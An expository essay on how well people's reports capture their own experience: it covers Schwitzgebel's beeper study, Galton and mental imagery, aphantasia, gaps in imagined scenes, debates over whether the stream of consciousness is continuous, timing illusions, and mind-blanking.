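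The most serious worry is that people may have made the stimulus error, reporting what was around them instead of what they experienced. When Schwitzgebel tried the beeper himself, he would close his eyes at the beep and recall a black street ahead and green trees to his left. He couldn't tell whether he was remembering an experience of the trees or just remembering the trees. He might also have been drawing on iconic memory, which on the thin view can hold things that people never experienced.

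He offers four replies:

1. Nearly everyone seemed to understand the difference, and at least once denied experiencing something that was there to be experienced.
2. If people had simply been listing their surroundings, they would have said yes almost every time in every group.
3. People described the far right of their visual field as blurry or vague, and blurriness belongs to the experience, not to the objects.
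4. People inclined towards the thin view should be alert to the difference between knowing that an object is nearby and experiencing it, yet their reports were much like everyone else's.

These replies make it unlikely that people were only listing their surroundings, but they don't rule out a milder version of the error. People usually remember what they were looking at better than what was off to one side, and they remember the position of their left foot least of all. Reports based on memory of the surroundings would therefore be most frequent for vision in general and less frequent for the far right and the foot, which is what Schwitzgebel found. Blurriness doesn't settle the question either, because a memory of an object can also be vague.

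### How the reports could be too thin

Participants in experiments often prefer middling answers to extreme ones. Schwitzgebel told people that answering yes every time, or no every time, would be acceptable and interesting. Most people reported vision every time, so this preference can't explain all the results. But it might explain the lower rates for touch and the edge of vision, if people felt sure enough to give an extreme answer only about vision in general.

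People may also overlook faint experience. Four of the eight people in the touch and left-foot groups said they had discovered a general sense of their whole body, like the man who felt his foot as only a small part of that sense. All four reported above-median rates, and three had at first favoured the thin view. They may have noticed something that others miss, or they may have found the idea appealing and started reporting experiences to fit it.

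Forgetting is the hardest problem. Participants who answer correctly in the first few seconds will probably give the same answer in the interview, since they can consult their notes. But a second or so passes between the experience and the judgement about it, and people who miss changes in a flickering photograph seem to lose a good deal in less time than that. If experience is very rich, most of it may never get into memory. Nobody can tell by introspection whether they had no feeling in their foot or had one and kept no memory of it.

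### Where Schwitzgebel comes down

In the 2007 paper, Schwitzgebel leans towards the view that experience is at least as rich as his participants reported, and possibly much richer. Faint experience and forgetting, two of the three problems he finds hardest, would make people report too little. He calls this conclusion tentative because the third problem, the stimulus error, would make them report too much, and he offers no answer to it.

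When Schwitzgebel wrote about the study again in a book chapter, the stimulus error worried him more and he no longer leaned either way. He reasons that if all the serious problems skewed the reports in the same direction, the reports would at least set a lower or an upper limit on how rich experience is. Since the problems skew them in both directions, experience could be anything from "radically sparse to radically abundant". He thinks further experiments could deal with the effects of the beeper, bias and the preference for middling answers, but he doubts that any study based on people's reports could avoid the other problems.

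He has a separate reason for not simply accepting his participants' moderate view. The thin view ties experience to attention, and the rich view ties it to the much wider range of things that people's senses respond to. Psychologists already have good evidence that people attend to some things and that their senses respond to many more. The moderate view needs something further to explain why people experience some unattended things and not others. A diffuse kind of attention could spread over several senses but not all of them, or intense concentration could use up resources that background sensations need. He wants independent evidence from behaviour before accepting either explanation. That is reasonable, though the lack of a ready-made explanation isn't itself evidence that the moderate view is false.

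### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the beeper study directly. The closest successor is Moore and Schwitzgebel's study of reading, in which a single beep interrupted each of 1,233 people as they read. The readers said whether they had been having visual images, hearing inner speech or seeing the words on the page. In 66% of cases they reported at least two of these at once, in 23% only one, and in 11% none.

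These figures favour the view that people have several kinds of experience at once, but inner speech and visual images are imagined, so the figures are weak evidence of how many senses are in experience together. Only 56% of the readers said they had experienced the words on the page, whereas Schwitzgebel's earlier participants reported some visual experience at 91% of moments. The wording may explain much of the difference, since people could have seen the page without experiencing its words as such. The readers were also untrained and had to answer as soon as a screen of questions replaced the passage. Hurlburt thinks many were partly reporting how they read the questions.

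In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce in the laboratory what happens when people notice a refrigerator's hum only as it stops. People heard a mixture of sounds, such as barking dogs and sirens, with a quiet hiss added on two-thirds of the trials. The other sounds stopped one by one until at most the hiss remained, and the experimenters asked, "Do you hear something?" Then the hiss stopped too, and they asked whether people had noticed any change. Finally, people heard two hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

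| When the hiss was playing, people... | Share of trials | Chose the right hiss |
|---|---|---|
| heard it, and noticed it stop | 68% | about 82% |
| denied hearing anything, but noticed it stop | 12% | about 71% |
| denied hearing anything, and noticed no change | 20% | about 54% |

The shares come from all 103 people. The accuracy figures are converted from the researchers' statistical estimates for the 40 people who had at least four trials of the middle kind (only 20 of them for the bottom row). Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

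Amir and colleagues conclude that in the middle row people experienced the hiss all along without having access to it, as Block's overflow argument would allow. They argue that unconscious processing should have been equal in the bottom two rows because the sound was the same, yet people did better than chance only when they had noticed the hiss stop. But the brain's response to the same sound varies, and people probably noticed the hiss stop on trials where that response was stronger. A stronger unconscious response would also have helped them choose. The difference between the two rows was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). People were also slightly less confident when they denied hearing the hiss but then noticed it stop than when they heard it throughout, so some may have half heard it and said no out of caution.

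In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people could identify a hiss from its end alone. They played hisses lasting 30 to 50 milliseconds, and people did worse than in the middle row. That counts against the idea that people worked out what the hiss had been like from its end, but not against unconscious processing over the several seconds before. Amir and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out unconscious processing, and that cases like the middle row were rare.

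Whichever explanation is right, people can deny hearing something and change their minds a moment later, even when they have been listening for it. Participants in the experiment did so after a little over a third of their denials. Schwitzgebel's participants had no sensation stop and prompt them to reconsider, because their shoes kept pressing on their feet when the beeper sounded.

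## How detailed mental images are

Forgetting was a serious problem for Schwitzgebel's beeper study, but it should matter less for mental images, because people can form an image and describe it while they still have it.

In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton published *Statistics of Mental Imagery*, the first large survey of how people describe their mental images. He asked people to picture their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning, and to say how bright the image was, whether all the objects were well defined at the same time, and whether the colours of the china, toast and so on looked natural.

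Galton ranked the replies of 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work. The man he ranked twelfth could see his breakfast table "quite as well in all particulars" as if it were in front of him. The 54th man could picture any object or group of objects, but not the whole table at once. The last man wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it."

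Most of the scientists Galton first asked said they did not know what he meant by mental imagery. He believed them, and he also believed the people outside science who described bright, colourful pictures and did not change their accounts when he pretended to doubt them. He concluded that people's images differ enormously and that scientists tend to have feeble ones.

### Do the images differ as much as the reports?

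Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* that people know their own imagery rather poorly. His first argument is that basic questions about an image are hard to answer. In a later chapter, *Galton's Other Folly*, he asks readers to picture the front of their house, then asks whether the chimney stays vivid while they concentrate on the front door, and whether it had a definite colour before they thought about its colour. Most of the people he has interviewed became unsure at some point, and he argues that if the questions are that hard, people could easily get them wrong.

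His second argument is that if some people's images are as good as eyesight and others have none, people should differ just as much on tasks that images would help with. Galton knew of a statesman who hesitated in his speeches because he kept seeing the manuscript with its crossings-out. Such a man should have an exceptional memory for the look of a page.

Researchers have looked for such differences mainly with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), in which people picture things such as a sunrise and rate each image on a five-point scale from no image at all to as vivid as normal vision. In 1995 the psychologist Stuart McKelvie reviewed the research on it and found no relationship between people's ratings and their ability to rotate shapes in their heads, and only an inconsistent one with visual memory. The ratings were more closely related to traits that have less to do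 with imagery, such as how easily people could be hypnotised. Schwitzgebel adds that some positive results would turn up even if the ratings were worthless, because students who have just claimed to have vivid images may try harder on the memory test that follows, and because journals prefer positive findings.

He infers that the reports differ more than the images do. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that people generally overestimate their images, since people who give the lowest ratings could be understating theirs.

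Peels (2016) replies in *The empirical case against introspection* that people can judge vividness only against their own images. If two people had the same image, one might call it vivid and the other dim, and neither would be wrong by their own standards. This explains much of the variation in the middle of the scale, but it works less well at the top, because the highest rating compares an image with the person's own eyesight, and people are acquainted with both.

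Peels also asks why vivid images should improve performance. Mentally rotating a shape requires its outline, and strong colours won't help. The point is weaker for memory, because someone who pictures the whole breakfast table should be able to list what was on it. But the image might be full of details that the person has misremembered.

Finally, Peels thinks the evidence is too mixed to support any conclusion. Of the 44 more recent studies that Schwitzgebel lists, 21 found no relationship between imagery reports and performance, ten found one, and 13 had mixed results. If there were no relationship, and each study had run a single test at the usual 5% threshold, only about two of the 44 should have come out positive. Ten did, although multiple tests and unpublished failures could account for the excess. The results are about what one would expect from a weak relationship, much weaker than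 Galton's replies would suggest.

### People who report no images

Some newer tests measure the body's responses to imagery instead of skill, and have been most useful for studying aphantasia, the absence or near-absence of mental imagery. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, estimate that around 3–5% of people have it. Most people with aphantasia report faint visual images, and about 0.7% of the population report none at all.

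People's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright light and widen when they imagine darkness, and they can't do this on purpose. The response is larger in people who report more vivid images. Frightening pictures made people sweat slightly whether or not they had mental imagery, but frightening written descriptions had a stronger effect on people with imagery, presumably because they pictured what they read.

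A third test uses binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown green horizontal lines and the other red vertical ones, people tend to be aware of one pattern at a time. Imagining the green lines beforehand makes people more likely to see the green ones. Across the whole population, people who report more vivid images show a larger effect, but the correlation disappears when researchers leave out people with no imagery.

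Vividness ratings are more informative when each person's ratings are compared only with their own. In *Evaluating the Mind's Eye* (Pearson, Rademaker and Tong, 2011), people imagined a pattern and rated its vividness before each binocular rivalry display, which showed a different pattern to each eye. They were more likely to see the pattern they had imagined on trials where they had rated it as more vivid.

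So people seem able to tell whether they have an image and whether it is more vivid than the last one, but they are bad at saying how their images compare with other people's. The psychologist John Richardson, whom Peels quotes, had argued for this distinction in 1980. The results are evidence against the view that imagery reports are mostly noise, but they also mean that an ordinary person's VVIQ score is a poor guide to how their images compare with other people's.

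Aphantasia also weakens Schwitzgebel's argument from performance. People with aphantasia give less detailed reports of past events, but not less accurate ones, and their working memory differs only slightly and inconsistently from other people's. People can also solve rotation problems without images, for example by describing the shapes to themselves in words. If people can manage these tasks with no images, scores on them are a poor guide to how vivid anyone's images are. Galton noticed something similar, remarking that men who said they had no mental pictures could become painters "of the rank of Royal Academicians".

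The prevalence figures make it hard to believe that most of Galton's scientists had no imagery. Later studies found that scientists and science students report images about as vivid as everyone else's, and some historians suspect Galton misread his data. His correspondents may also have objected to his wording. One complained that calling his memory of a scene an image that he "saw" was only a figure of speech. If he had images but wouldn't call them that, he underreported his imagery.

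### Stripes without a number

A mental image can be vivid without being detailed. Philosophers often use the example of a tiger. Most people who imagine one picture its stripes but can't say how many there are.

A photograph of a tiger shows a definite number of stripes, whether or not anyone counts them, while the words "a striped tiger" leave the number open. A mental image may be like the words, with stripes but no particular number of them. If so, a person who can't say how many stripes the imagined tiger has isn't missing any detail of the image.

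Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mental image can leave details unspecified. John Locke thought he could form the idea of a triangle with no particular proportions. George Berkeley thought this was impossible, and that anyone who imagines a man must imagine him as tall, short or middle-sized. Schwitzgebel leans towards Locke, but doubts that anyone could picture a circle and a triangle side by side without picturing which was on the left.

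People who say they have a clear image of a tiger are therefore not mistaken just because they can't count its stripes. They would be mistaken if they thought the image had a definite number. Schwitzgebel accepts that it would be perverse to demand the number, but he thinks it is fair to ask whether the image has one, and that people who know their images well should be able to answer.

The tiger example is also a poor test of whether images are less detailed than sight, because people can't say at a glance how many stripes a real tiger has. A better test would be whether people's images lack something that anyone would notice in a real scene.

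### The colour of the ball

Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, looked for gaps in people's mental images in five studies with more than 1,800 people. In the first, people imagined, as vividly as they could, a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then said whether their image had included each of nine properties, including the ball's size and colour, the table's shape and the person's height and hair colour.

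In the first study, 78% of people said they had not pictured at least two of the nine details they were asked about (Scientific American, *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*). Nearly everyone had pictured the size of the ball and a strong majority its colour, but far fewer had pictured the person's hair or height (Discover, *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details*). The second study used four other scenes, such as a person putting fruit in a bag in a supermarket. Nearly everyone imagined where a person was in relation to an animal, but about 80% said the person's clothes were not part of their image (Ullman, 2023, *The Mind's Lazy Eye*).

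People may have said no when they meant that they had forgotten. In the third study, they could also answer "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "Other", but did so only about 4% of the time. This rules out forgetting that people were aware of, but some could still have pictured a blue shirt and forgotten it immediately, without knowing they had ever pictured it.

*Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, a follow-up preprint, tested a version of this possibility with 3,895 people. If people form detailed images and then fail to notice or remember parts of them, they should tend to miss the same things in images as in real pictures that they see only briefly. The study found no correlation between what people missed in images and what they missed in pictures. Images also seemed to develop in a regular order, with the main objects and their positions first,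 then physical properties, and colours and textures last. These results are good evidence that the gaps aren't just lapses of ordinary perception, though people could still forget parts of their images differently from how they miss things in pictures.

Arslan and Kominsky, in *Blind spots in the mind's eye* (2025), found even larger gaps. They gave 38 people at least a minute to imagine a truck driver avoiding a cow on a country road. On average, people said they had pictured 54% of the nine features on the researchers' list, and nobody had pictured all nine.

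### Do people think their images are complete?

People in these studies readily admitted the gaps when "no" was one of the possible answers. This seems to count against the idea that they overestimate the detail of their images, but they might not have mentioned the gaps without that option.

In Bigelow and colleagues' fifth study, people could type whatever they liked, including that they hadn't pictured the clothes, but 99% described them. One person mentioned a fitted black shirt, light blue jeans ripped at the cuffs and white trainers with a red streak.

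Ullman thinks people were confabulating, or making up details without realising it. He accepts that they might instead have had detailed images all along, but finds this less plausible. A third possibility, a version of the refrigerator light, is that being asked about the clothes led people to picture some. They would then have described their image correctly as it was when they answered, and been wrong only if they thought the clothes had been there before the question.

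Both kinds of question may bias people's answers. An open question about the clothes suggests that people pictured some, while a list of nine yes-or-no questions may suggest that nobody is expected to have pictured everything. The true share of people who left out the clothes could be lower than 80%, but it is unlikely to be close to 1%.

Vivid images had gaps too. People who reported more vivid images tended to have pictured more of the properties, but the link was very weak. Ullman told Scientific American that some people call an image "super vivid, like real life" and then say they didn't bother with the colour of the ball. These statements contradict each other if "like real life" means that nothing is missing, but people might only mean that the parts they pictured were bright and clear.

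The psychologist John McCoy, who co-wrote the study, thinks people are often unaware of how little their images contain until someone asks. That is plausible, but these results don't establish it, because the researchers don't seem to have asked people how complete they thought their images were before going through the list. A vividness rating isn't a substitute, for the reason just given. Levin and his colleagues, by contrast, could compare people's predictions about noticing changes with what they noticed.

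People may be more mistaken about whether their images are consistent. In another of Arslan and Kominsky's experiments, 15 people spent at least a minute imagining a man pacing about his house. The sun shines into his eyes through one window, and a cat on the opposite windowsill casts a long shadow into the room. Only two people spotted the contradiction, even after being told that the story contained an error. Seven found a more obvious one, about the position of a couch and a window. If people had been looking at something like a picture of the whole room, they should have easily noticed light coming from both sides. More likely, they imagined one part of the story at a time and never had both windows in mind at once.

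### A face with nothing wrong with it

An example from Hurlburt's beeper studies, which Schwitzgebel quotes in *Galton's Other Folly*, suggests that a mental image can include an indistinct face without being dim or out of focus. Missing detail is easy to mistake for poor quality because a photograph with a blurred face is a bad photograph of that face.

Susan, a college student, disapproved of her roommate Helen's relationships with boys. When a beeper sounded, she was picturing Helen, wearing only a bra, sitting on their couch with a boy. Susan saw Helen, the couch and the bra clearly, but the boy's face was "unelaborated or indistinct".

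The rest of the image was sharp, so Susan's imagery wasn't generally weak. The face also seems to be what she could most easily do without, since her complaint was about Helen and any boy would do. This is an interpretation, since nothing in the description says that she left the face out on purpose, and she may have pictured it and forgotten it before the interview. But if it is right, the image was a picture of Helen with a boy, not a degraded picture of some particular boy, just as an image of a tiger can have stripes without having a definite number of them.

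Galton's questionnaire would have been a poor measure of Susan's imagery. He asked whether all the objects in the image were well defined at the same time. She would have had to say no, and that answer would have counted towards a low place in his ranking.

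## Whether experience is continuous and orderly

Susan's image of Helen on the couch came from a single moment. People also have beliefs about how one moment of experience leads to the next, and they usually describe a continuous stream.

### Flights and perchings

James made the image of experience as a stream famous in *The Principles of Psychology*. He rejected the words "chain" and "train" because they suggest separate pieces joined together. He meant two things by calling thought continuous. First, after an interruption such as sleep, people feel that their experience belongs with what came before, as part of the same self. Second, the changes from one moment to the next are never completely abrupt. James argued that people hear even a clap of thunder as breaking the silence, so a trace of the silence carries over. He compared such changes to the joint in a bamboo stem, which doesn't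 interrupt the wood.

The stream of consciousness moves at different speeds, and James compared it to a bird's life of "flights and perchings". During the perchings, people hold something steady in mind, such as an image. During the flights, they pass from one such thing to the next and mostly feel relations. James thought there was a feeling of "and", of "if" and of "but", just as there is a feeling of cold.

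The flights of thought are hard to observe. If people stop a thought partway to examine it, it is no longer in transition, and they usually find only the last word they were saying to themselves. If they wait until the thought reaches its conclusion, the conclusion is so much more vivid that it obscures the transition. James compared the attempt to turning up a gas lamp fast enough to see what the darkness looks like.

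If James is right, introspection makes thought look more like a row of separate stops than it is, so people who examine their experience would tend to underestimate its continuity. But his argument also makes the flights impossible to test, since he predicts that people will fail to find them. He gives one reason to believe in them that doesn't depend on introspection. Brain activity never dies away instantly, he argues, so each state must overlap with the next. That is a good reason to expect overlap in the brain, but people might still experience only the newer state.

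### A stream that keeps restarting

In his *London Review of Books* essay "The Sense of the Self", the philosopher Galen Strawson estimates from introspection that unbroken stretches of experience last a few seconds at most. When he is alone and thinking, he finds that he keeps returning to consciousness from a momentary but complete absence of it, often to the same thought he had just left. He calls consciousness "a series of comings-to". He allows that experience may be more continuous when music or a fast game holds a person's attention, and he thinks people overlook the breaks much as they overlook their own blinks.

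Strawson considers the objection that he creates the breaks by looking for them. He replies that even if he did, this would be a striking fact about how consciousness appears to itself, and that people sometimes notice the breaks without looking for them. He concedes that in a sense nobody can settle the question, because that would require observing something while it was unobserved.

His point about spontaneous awareness is weaker than it seems. A person who suddenly "comes to" has a present thought and no memory of the instant before it. The same would be true if they had been conscious during that instant but didn't remember it, so they can't tell a lapse of consciousness from a lapse of memory by noticing that something is missing.

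Dainton, a philosopher who defends the idea of a stream of consciousness, says he doesn't find what Strawson finds. Shores (2013), in *Ch. 5 of Dainton's Stream of Consciousness*, quotes his reply. Dainton agrees that his thinking is often scrappy. But when he drifts from composing a sentence into a daydream, he doesn't find himself "in total silence or darkness", because he goes on feeling his body and hearing and seeing his surroundings. He calls this the phenomenal background, and thinks it continues while trains of thought stop and start.

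Dainton also says that people rarely notice the background, so he may be making the refrigerator-light error. He finds the background whenever he asks himself about it, but someone who holds the thin view will say that asking produced it. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* proposes instead that Strawson's habit of "reflecting very hard" stops him from noticing a background that is there. Each side can therefore attribute the other's report to the act of introspecting.

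The two reports may not conflict. Dainton concedes that conscious thought contains frequent breaks, and the background experience he describes could fill them. Only Strawson's stronger claim, that there is no experience at all during the breaks, conflicts with this.

### A gap in experience is not an experience of a gap

Dennett goes further than Strawson. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), he writes that consciousness is strikingly discontinuous and that "its apparent continuity" is also striking. He thinks both can be true because the brain can leave something out without registering the omission.

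Dennett's main example is the blind spot, the patch of each retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. It covers about six degrees of the visual field, enough to hold ten full moons in a row. People looking at a plaid surface with one eye see no hole in it, and many researchers say that the brain fills in the missing plaid. He thinks the brain has no need to, because it has already classed the whole area as plaid. Noticing a hole would require a signal that something was missing, and the brain receives none from the blind spot.

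The same reasoning applies to time. If a person's experience stopped for half a second, they would experience the moment before and then the moment after, with nothing in between. They would not experience a blank, because a blank experience is still an experience. A day with a thousand such breaks could seem as continuous as a day without any, so we cannot conclude that experience is unbroken just because it seems so.

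James had already written that nobody should expect consciousness to notice its own interruptions, any more than they would expect an eye, which can't hear, to notice silence. He allowed that unfelt gaps might be more common than people suppose. He claimed only that thought is *sensibly* continuous, meaning that it feels continuous to the person who has it. Finding gaps would therefore not refute him, though it would refute anyone who concludes from the feeling that there are no gaps.

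But the argument gives no reason to believe in the gaps. If a day would seem unbroken with or without them, its seeming unbroken supports neither view. Dennett has removed one argument for continuity, but anyone who says that experience is discontinuous needs separate evidence. The blind spot doesn't provide it, because it is a spatial gap in what the eye receives, and the dispute is about whether experience itself sometimes stops.

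Rashbrook-Cooper (2016), in *The stream of consciousness*, objects to defining the stream by the absence of gaps, partly because that definition invites the worry that the stream might be an illusion. He distinguishes two features that make experience stream-like, flow and continuity, and explains both by treating episodes of experience as extended in time. On this kind of account, people who say their experience flows may be describing something they do experience, such as one note giving way to another, rather than making a claim about every instant of the day.

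### "Am I conscious now?"

In *There is no stream of consciousness* (2002), Blackmore describes how for many years she had her students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as possible every day. They reported that they always seemed to be conscious when they asked, but became less and less sure that they had been conscious a moment earlier.

Blackmore also uses the example of a reader who turns a page, realises that a clock is striking, remembers that it has already struck several times, and can carry on counting. She thinks there is no answer to whether the earlier strokes were in the reader's experience when they sounded. On her account, many processes run in the brain at once, and none of them is "in" or "out" of consciousness. When something prompts a person to ask what they were conscious of a moment before, the brain puts together a story about what was in the stream, and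 it seems to the person that the stream had been running all along.

This goes beyond saying that the stream of experience has gaps, because if no facts settle what was in experience before the question, no facts settle whether there was a gap either. But other accounts explain the clock example at least as well, without a story made up afterwards. The reader may have heard the first strokes dimly without attending to them, as the rich view holds, or the strokes may have gone into a brief memory for sounds and reached experience only when the reader attended to them.

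The students' growing uncertainty is also ambiguous. It shows that they stopped trusting their belief about the moment before, which was sensible given the refrigerator light, but people can be unsure whether they were conscious and still have been conscious. The students were also studying with a teacher who doubted the stream of consciousness. Blackmore admits that her own new way of hearing might be "some idiosyncratic delusion", and says she wants to show only that other ways of experiencing the world are possible. Her other main evidence, change blindness, concerns how much of a scene people keep from one view to the next, not whether experience stops in between.

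### The spot that changes colour on the way

Timing experiments further challenge the idea that experience is an orderly stream. In 1976 Kolers and von Grünau flashed two spots of different colours in rapid succession, a short distance apart. Observers saw a single spot that moved from the first place to the second and abruptly changed colour on the way, and they could show with a pointer where it had changed. But they could not have known the new colour until the second spot appeared, when the moving spot should already have passed the halfway point.

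The same thing happens with touch. In the "cutaneous rabbit", a device taps a person several times at the wrist, then several times further up the arm, then at the elbow. People feel evenly spaced taps hopping up the arm. The second tap fell on the wrist, but people report it further up the arm, where they could not have placed it before the later taps arrived.

There are at least three explanations, and they differ on whether people describe their experience correctly.

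| Explanation | What happened | The report of a change on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The brain waited for the second flash before producing any experience | Correct about the experience |
| Revision | People first experienced the spot without the change, then lost that experience when a new version replaced it | Leaves out the earlier experience |
| No fact of the matter | The brain reached the verdict "one spot, changed colour", and nothing else settles what people experienced when | Has nothing further to be wrong about |

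Dainton has defended delay, and the philosopher Rick Grush defends revision. Dennett favours the last explanation, arguing that the brain doesn't need to produce the intermediate stages of the movement for an inner observer. A sentence can describe the moon moving round the earth without itself moving. Similarly, the brain can represent a continuous movement without a continuous series of pictures.

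Each of the first two has a drawback. Grush points out that if the brain waits before producing an experience, it must do so all the time and for every sense, since it can't know in advance when a second flash is coming. Dennett adds that people's reaction times to such flashes are evidence against a delay. Revision requires people to have had a brief experience that none of them can report, which is very hard to test.

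None of the three implies that experience has gaps. The experiments undermine the assumption that people report events in the order they experienced them. According to *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016), under some conditions people even perceive the first of two stimuli as coming after the second.

### Experience in separate updates

Herzog and colleagues conclude that conscious perception isn't continuous. Their strongest evidence is that images shown in quick succession can fuse. If a red disc and then a green disc appear briefly in the same place, people see one yellow disc. Verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars with one bar shifted slightly sideways, also fuse. When a vernier shifted to the left is followed by one shifted to the right, people see a single vernier whose shift combines the two.

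The two verniers together lasted 60 milliseconds. The experimenters then applied a magnetic pulse to the visual areas at the back of the head. Depending on its timing, the pulse gave either the first or the second vernier more influence on what people saw, and it still had an effect 400 milliseconds after the verniers appeared. The researchers infer that the brain was still combining the two and that people had not yet consciously seen either. If so, the unconscious stage lasted almost seven times as long as the display.

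Herzog and colleagues propose two stages. First, the brain analyses what reaches the senses unconsciously and almost continuously, with fine timing. Then, when it settles on an interpretation, everything in that interpretation becomes conscious at once, including durations. People experience a green line shown for 50 milliseconds as having lasted that long, just as they experience it as green, but the experience itself doesn't last 50 milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues compare this to a traveller who sums up a week's holiday in one sentence that mentions three days in Tuscany and four by the sea.

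Their colleagues have since looked for the two stages in recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) showed people a central line followed by pairs of lines on either side, which looks like two streams moving outwards. If one line has a shift in it, the whole stream seems to have it. When one line had a shift, people named its direction correctly 70% of the time. When two lines had shifts in opposite directions, they scored 47%, no better than guessing.

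The recordings nevertheless differed depending on whether the stream contained one shift or two, and on when the second occurred. A pattern over the back of the head appeared about 200 milliseconds after a shifted line, and a different pattern, further forward, replaced it roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds after the start of the stream. Menétrey and colleagues interpret this change as the transition from unconscious processing to conscious perception. In earlier experiments, the brain combined shifts that fell within a window of about 290 to 450 milliseconds, and people could report two shifts separately if they were further apart than that.

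These experiments show that the brain combines events over several hundred milliseconds before people can report them. They don't show as clearly that people experienced nothing in the meantime. Menétrey and colleagues count the first stage as unconscious because people couldn't report the individual shifts. But anyone who accepts overflow will again offer the revision explanation, that people might have experienced the shifts briefly and lost them when the combined version replaced them.

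The idea that experience comes in frames has its own difficulties. White's 2018 survey, as described in the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), found no consistent evidence for any particular frame length. White also raised the problem of how the brain determines where one frame ends and the next begins, but didn't think the idea had been decisively refuted. An older proposal was that everything within a "moment" of 50 to 60 milliseconds counts as simultaneous. But Elliott and Giersch report in *What Happens in a Moment* (2016) that the brain processes some events within such a moment one after another.

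Herzog and colleagues reject simple frames too. People can see movement between two images only 3 milliseconds apart, and a camera that took a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss the second image. Yet they can judge two discs to be simultaneous when one appears about 40 milliseconds after the other. The two-stage model allows for both results because it separates the timing of the analysis from the timing of experience. It also doesn't give conscious percepts a fixed length, so White's first objection is less of a problem for it. The model still has to explain why the brain settles on an interpretation at one moment and not another. The researchers say that a percept arises when processing reaches a stable state, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown what distinguishes such states in the brain.

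Philosophers who defend the stream have a more basic objection, which is that having experiences one after another is not enough to experience succession. Dainton asks readers to imagine five people at a tennis match who each open their eyes for an instant, one after another. Together they have five successive glimpses, but none of them sees the ball move. This is a problem for any theory that builds the stream from still pictures, but less so for Herzog's, in which a single percept can represent movement and duration.

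### Are separate updates gaps?

Even if the two-stage model is right, it leaves open whether experience has gaps. Herzog and colleagues say that each conscious percept might last until the next one replaces it, as a digital watch shows the same minute until the next begins. Experience would then change in steps, without gaps. Or each percept might last only an instant, with nothing in experience until the next. Their experiments can't distinguish these two possibilities.

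When an experience feels smooth, such as hearing a pitch rise gradually, people tend to infer that it must be continuous, with further pitches between any two. Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that an experience made of separate steps could feel just as smooth, as long as neighbouring moments have neighbouring pitches and the experience skips none of the possible steps. Counting from one to ten, for example, skips no whole numbers, even though they are separate. An experience feels gappy when it jumps over intermediate values, as in a leap from C to F sharp. People can therefore tell by introspection that the pitch rose smoothly, but not whether it rose continuously or in tiny steps.

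### When people say that nothing was in mind

A more direct way to look for gaps is to interrupt people and ask. In 2013 the psychologists Adrian Ward and Daniel Wegner described what they called mind-blanking, in which people report that their minds were blank rather than wandering. Readers they interrupted said their minds had been blank about 18% of the time. *Where is my mind?*, a 2025 review by Andrillon, Lutz and colleagues, puts the usual rate at between 5% and 20%, with large differences between people. People report blanks more often when they are short of sleep or have been concentrating for a long time.

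If all these reports were accurate, and the rates held throughout a 16-hour day, people would spend between 48 minutes and a little over three hours a day with nothing in mind. Both assumptions are doubtful, because experimenters usually collect these reports during dull tasks, and "nothing" can mean several things.

Someone who says that nothing was in their mind may mean only that they had no thoughts. Melanie, whose mind was "kind of empty" as she brushed her teeth, was still experiencing the brushing. Dainton would say the same of most blanks, since a reader whose thoughts have stopped may still see the page and feel the chair. Some of Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers reported none of the three kinds of experience they were asked about, but the questions didn't cover their bodies or the sounds in the room.

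They may also have had a thought and forgotten it. As with Strawson's comings-to, a thought in the second before the question that left no trace would be indistinguishable from no thought. Ward and Wegner also recognised the possibility that people sometimes fail to keep track of what their minds are doing.

Andrillon and colleagues review evidence that blanks tend to come with signs of low alertness, including slow brain waves like those of sleep. This makes it unlikely that people say "nothing" only to avoid the effort of describing a thought. But a drowsy brain probably also stores memories badly, so the slow waves are about as consistent with forgetting as with an empty mind.

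The rates also don't measure how long the blanks last. A rate of 10% could mean one six-minute blank in every hour or 360 one-second blanks. Questions like these can't reliably catch breaks as brief as Strawson's, because the person will be conscious again by the time they have understood the question.

### Two things at once, or ten

People often speak of a train of thought, as if experience held one topic at a time and moved from each to the next. The detours and stalls Strawson describes are evidence against the idea that thought moves in an orderly way, and Dainton doesn't dispute them. Hurlburt's beeper interviews also cast doubt on the idea that experience holds only one topic at a time.

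At the moment of the beep, one of his participants, Jane, was attending to a brain scanner and also picturing an office, and neither led to the other. She may have switched quickly between them and merged them in her notes, as some researchers suspect happens when people report seeing and hearing at the same instant. But if her description is right, her experience contained two unrelated things at once, and describing it as one line of thought would have left one of them out.

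James thought that people name each thought after its main object and so overlook the many other things they are "dimly" aware of at the same time. This habit could make experience seem more orderly than it is, because someone who reports only the main object of each moment will produce a neat list.

Another participant, Fran, reported having up to ten images at once. If she was right, she experienced far more at once than the thin view allows, and more than twice as many items as usually fit in working memory. Her case can't show what is typical, but if genuine, it would refute a limit that is supposed to hold for everyone.

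Fran may have been mistaken. She might have had a few images in rapid succession, or known that she had been picturing ten things without picturing all of them at the beep. Nobody could check her count, and an interviewer can influence what someone reports. But Hurlburt seems to favour the thin view, so his expectations would more likely have lowered her count than raised it.

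## What first-person reports can show

In 2007 Schwitzgebel turned doubts like those about Fran's ten images into a general argument that people judge their own experience badly even while they are having it, and even when they are calm, sincere and in no hurry.

He allows that someone looking straight at a bright red object would find it hard to be mistaken about having an experience of red, as would someone in severe pain about being in pain. But people are just as sure that there is a desk in front of them, so these cases don't show that introspection is more reliable than eyesight. He thinks it is less reliable in most other cases.

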